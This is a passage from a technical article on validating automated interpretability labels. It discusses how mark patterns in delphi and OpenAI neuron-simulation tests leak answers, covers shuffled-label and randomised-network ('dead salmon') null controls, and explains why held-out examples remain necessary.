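| Built with delphi | Accept if one fixed position is unmarked | 0.978 | no stored scores |
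| OpenAI's neurons (simulation) | Predict activity in the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last row gives correlations. Its rule works because OpenAI's files list the strongest passages first. GPT-4 did not see that order, so the row shows what one can score without a label, not that GPT-4 used the order. SAEBench's detection test avoids the problem of marks by showing passages without them.

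The advantage of such rules has a simple limit. Let *TV* be the largest difference, between activating and silent passages, in the probability of any set of mark patterns. Then every rule that depends only on the marks satisfies

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + TV).$$

In the delphi tests, one position is marked in every silent passage but in only 4.3 per cent of activating ones. The difference is 0.957, so a rule based on that position can score about 0.98. If the marks followed the same distribution in both groups, *TV* would be zero and every such rule would score 0.5. A researcher could do this by giving each silent passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating one. Chen worked out this remedy but did not build a test with it.

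Using new passages does not remove these clues, because the software adds them whenever it prepares a test. All the scores in the table could occur even if the labelling and test data were completely separate.

### Replacing the label with another feature's

A researcher can test whether a scorer uses the label by giving it the label of a different feature and keeping everything else the same. If the score hardly changes, it did not depend on the label.

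Chen did this on passages without the position clue. For 49 GPT-2 features, Chen cut 64-token windows from web text, letting the strongest activation fall anywhere in the window, and added random windows. Two scorers, Jev and Llama 3.1 8B, predicted the activation on each token. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

| Scorer | Correlation with the true label | With a shuffled label |
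|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Guessing the same position for every feature scored at most 0.015, so both scorers used the labels. A harder baseline, which uses the true activations to pick the best position for each feature, scored 0.171. Jev beat this baseline on 38 of the 49 features, but Llama beat it on only 25, about as many as expected by chance.

A correlation over many passages can also be high because the scorer recognises which passages are active, without knowing which tokens in them matter. The score splits into two parts:

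$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_w + \eta\,\hat\eta\; r_b$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the passages' averages. The share of the variance between passages is $\eta^2$ for the true activations and $\hat\eta^2$ for the predictions. A prediction that is constant within each passage has $\hat\eta = 1$, so the first term vanishes and the score is at most $\eta$.

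For Jev on the new windows, the two parts are 0.285 and 0.045, so most of its score came from picking out tokens within passages. On OpenAI's passages, $\eta$ averages 0.288, so predictions based only on each passage's average activation could beat GPT-4's 0.160. The simulation score alone therefore can't show that GPT-4 identified the right tokens.

### Whether the clues changed any conclusion

The middle-token rule's score of 0.979 depends on a reconstruction. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the public code and had to infer which version of it to use. If the marks in silent passages fall at random positions instead, the rule scores 0.880 and beats the language models on 523 of 1,001 runs, which is not a significant advantage (p = 0.16). The rule that counts marks does not depend on their positions, so its score of 0.969 is more reliable.

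There is also little evidence that the language models used the middle-token clue. Each of three scorers accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages in which the middle token was unmarked, and they rejected all five non-activating passages in which it was marked. But these numbers are small, and the scorers tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks also worked well. They may have used the number of marks, or sharply active features may be easier to score by either method.

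Heap and colleagues based the scoring in their random-transformer study on delphi. If their version marked passages as the current one does, a scorer that used those marks would have done well even in the noise control, where the features have no pattern. Scores in that control stayed near chance, so the scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, probably did not use any such marks there.

Chen also tested whether the position clue changes which features look best labelled. Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on the new windows, but the two rankings of features were similar (rank correlation 0.732). The fall may be partly due to longer passages and a different mix of active and random ones. A planned test did not show that the clue reorders features. In simulated data, however, the same test did not detect the clue until it made up 60 per cent of the score, so the test could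 have missed a smaller effect on the ranking.

The clues clearly mattered when Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's passages. The scorer reached 0.526 on features it had not seen, and a copy trained without labels reached 0.438. On the new windows, the scorer trained with labels fell to 0.193. Testing on held-out features had therefore not shown how little the scorer depended on the labels.

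Chen's paper is a single-author preprint, and only one autoencoder had a large number of stored tests. The results are good evidence that the size of a fuzzing score means little unless it is compared with the score of the best rule that ignores the label, but they are not evidence that published comparisons between features are wrong.

### The dead salmon

In the 2009 salmon study, researchers asked a dead fish to judge the emotions of people in photographs, and some of its voxels seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its example is a BERT model with random weights, which was given 300 IMDb film reviews. The paper averaged the activations over each review, reduced them to principal components (the directions along which they vary most), and correlated each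 component with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. The paper deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and says that a correction would probably remove these significant results.

A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss because cross-validation tested the probe on held-out reviews. But a random network still passes on information about the words in a review, and words such as "awful" are strong clues to its sentiment, so the probe's accuracy does not show that BERT has learned anything about sentiment.

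The paper therefore proposes comparing each finding with the same analysis of many randomised networks. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the trained network and $T_b$ the result for random network *b* out of *B*, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. In a larger experiment with 1,000 reviews and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on versions with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers differed significantly. The test can also confirm learning, as in Pythia-160M, where the final layers predicted the locations of named places significantly better than layers with random weights.

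These experiments concern probes, but a label score could replace *T*. This would take more computing time because each random network needs its own autoencoder. Heap and colleagues report about 70 hours on one GPU for each version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so 20 random versions would take about 1,400 hours. Twenty random versions of the smallest model would take about 20 hours.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists null tests that need less computation, including a random rotation of the activation vectors. The rotation turns each neuron into an arbitrary direction, which makes it a useful comparison for neurons. The test would be uninformative for features if the researcher retrained the autoencoder on the rotated vectors, because they contain the same features in new directions.

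### Several explanations that fit equally well

Some explanations pass every comparison with a random network even though other explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls an interpretability question identifiable if exactly one candidate explanation has the smallest error on the chosen tests. It argues that many common questions are not identifiable.

Its smallest example is a network with one input, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Explanations that use only A, only B, or both all predict every output correctly. Testing more inputs of the same kind doesn't distinguish between them, and a preference for simplicity still leaves A and B tied. A researcher can distinguish between them by intervening on the nodes. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs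 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only A.

Labels can tie in the same way. Suppose the earlier rivals "legal citations" and "abbreviations followed by numbers" differ on only 20 of the 10,000 passages in a corpus. A random test of 100 passages would have about an 82 per cent chance of including none of those 20, so both labels would get the same score.

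If no available text separates the candidates, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. This is sensible for labels, but a label that nobody proposed could fit just as well.

### Why these controls still need held-out examples

Each control addresses a different fault, and each can leave a bad label in place.

| Control | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
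| Random network | The average score does not depend on training | Which individual labels are wrong |
| Random autoencoder or directions | The average score does not depend on the learned features | Which individual labels are wrong |
| Rule that ignores the label | The way passages were prepared gives away the answer | A wrong label in a test without such clues |
| Shuffled labels | The scorer does equally well with any label | A label that fits only its own examples |
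| Passages on which two labels disagree | A rival label fits better | Labels that nobody proposed |

Shuffled labels can even make a circular test look better. In the earlier example with random sentences, the reader's label always passes on the ten sentences that produced it, while a label from another random set passes on them only about 1 per cent of the time. The gap makes the reader's label look informative, although both labels are coincidences. On ten new sentences, both would pass about 1 per cent of the time.

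A random baseline can show that many labels are coincidences, but not which ones. Suppose the same reader finds labels for 60 per cent of the units in a trained network and for 44 per cent of random sets of examples. If every unit with a real pattern gets a label, about 29 per cent of the units have a real pattern and another 31 per cent are labelled by chance, so about half of the labels are coincidences. Retesting each label on ten new top examples from its unit would remove nearly all the coincidental labels and keep most of the real ones.

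The new examples must also come from the whole activation range. If they were all passages that activate the unit strongly, the earlier label that fitted only 3 per cent of a unit's activations would score higher than both a shuffled label and any rule that ignores labels, even if the way the passages were prepared gave no clues.
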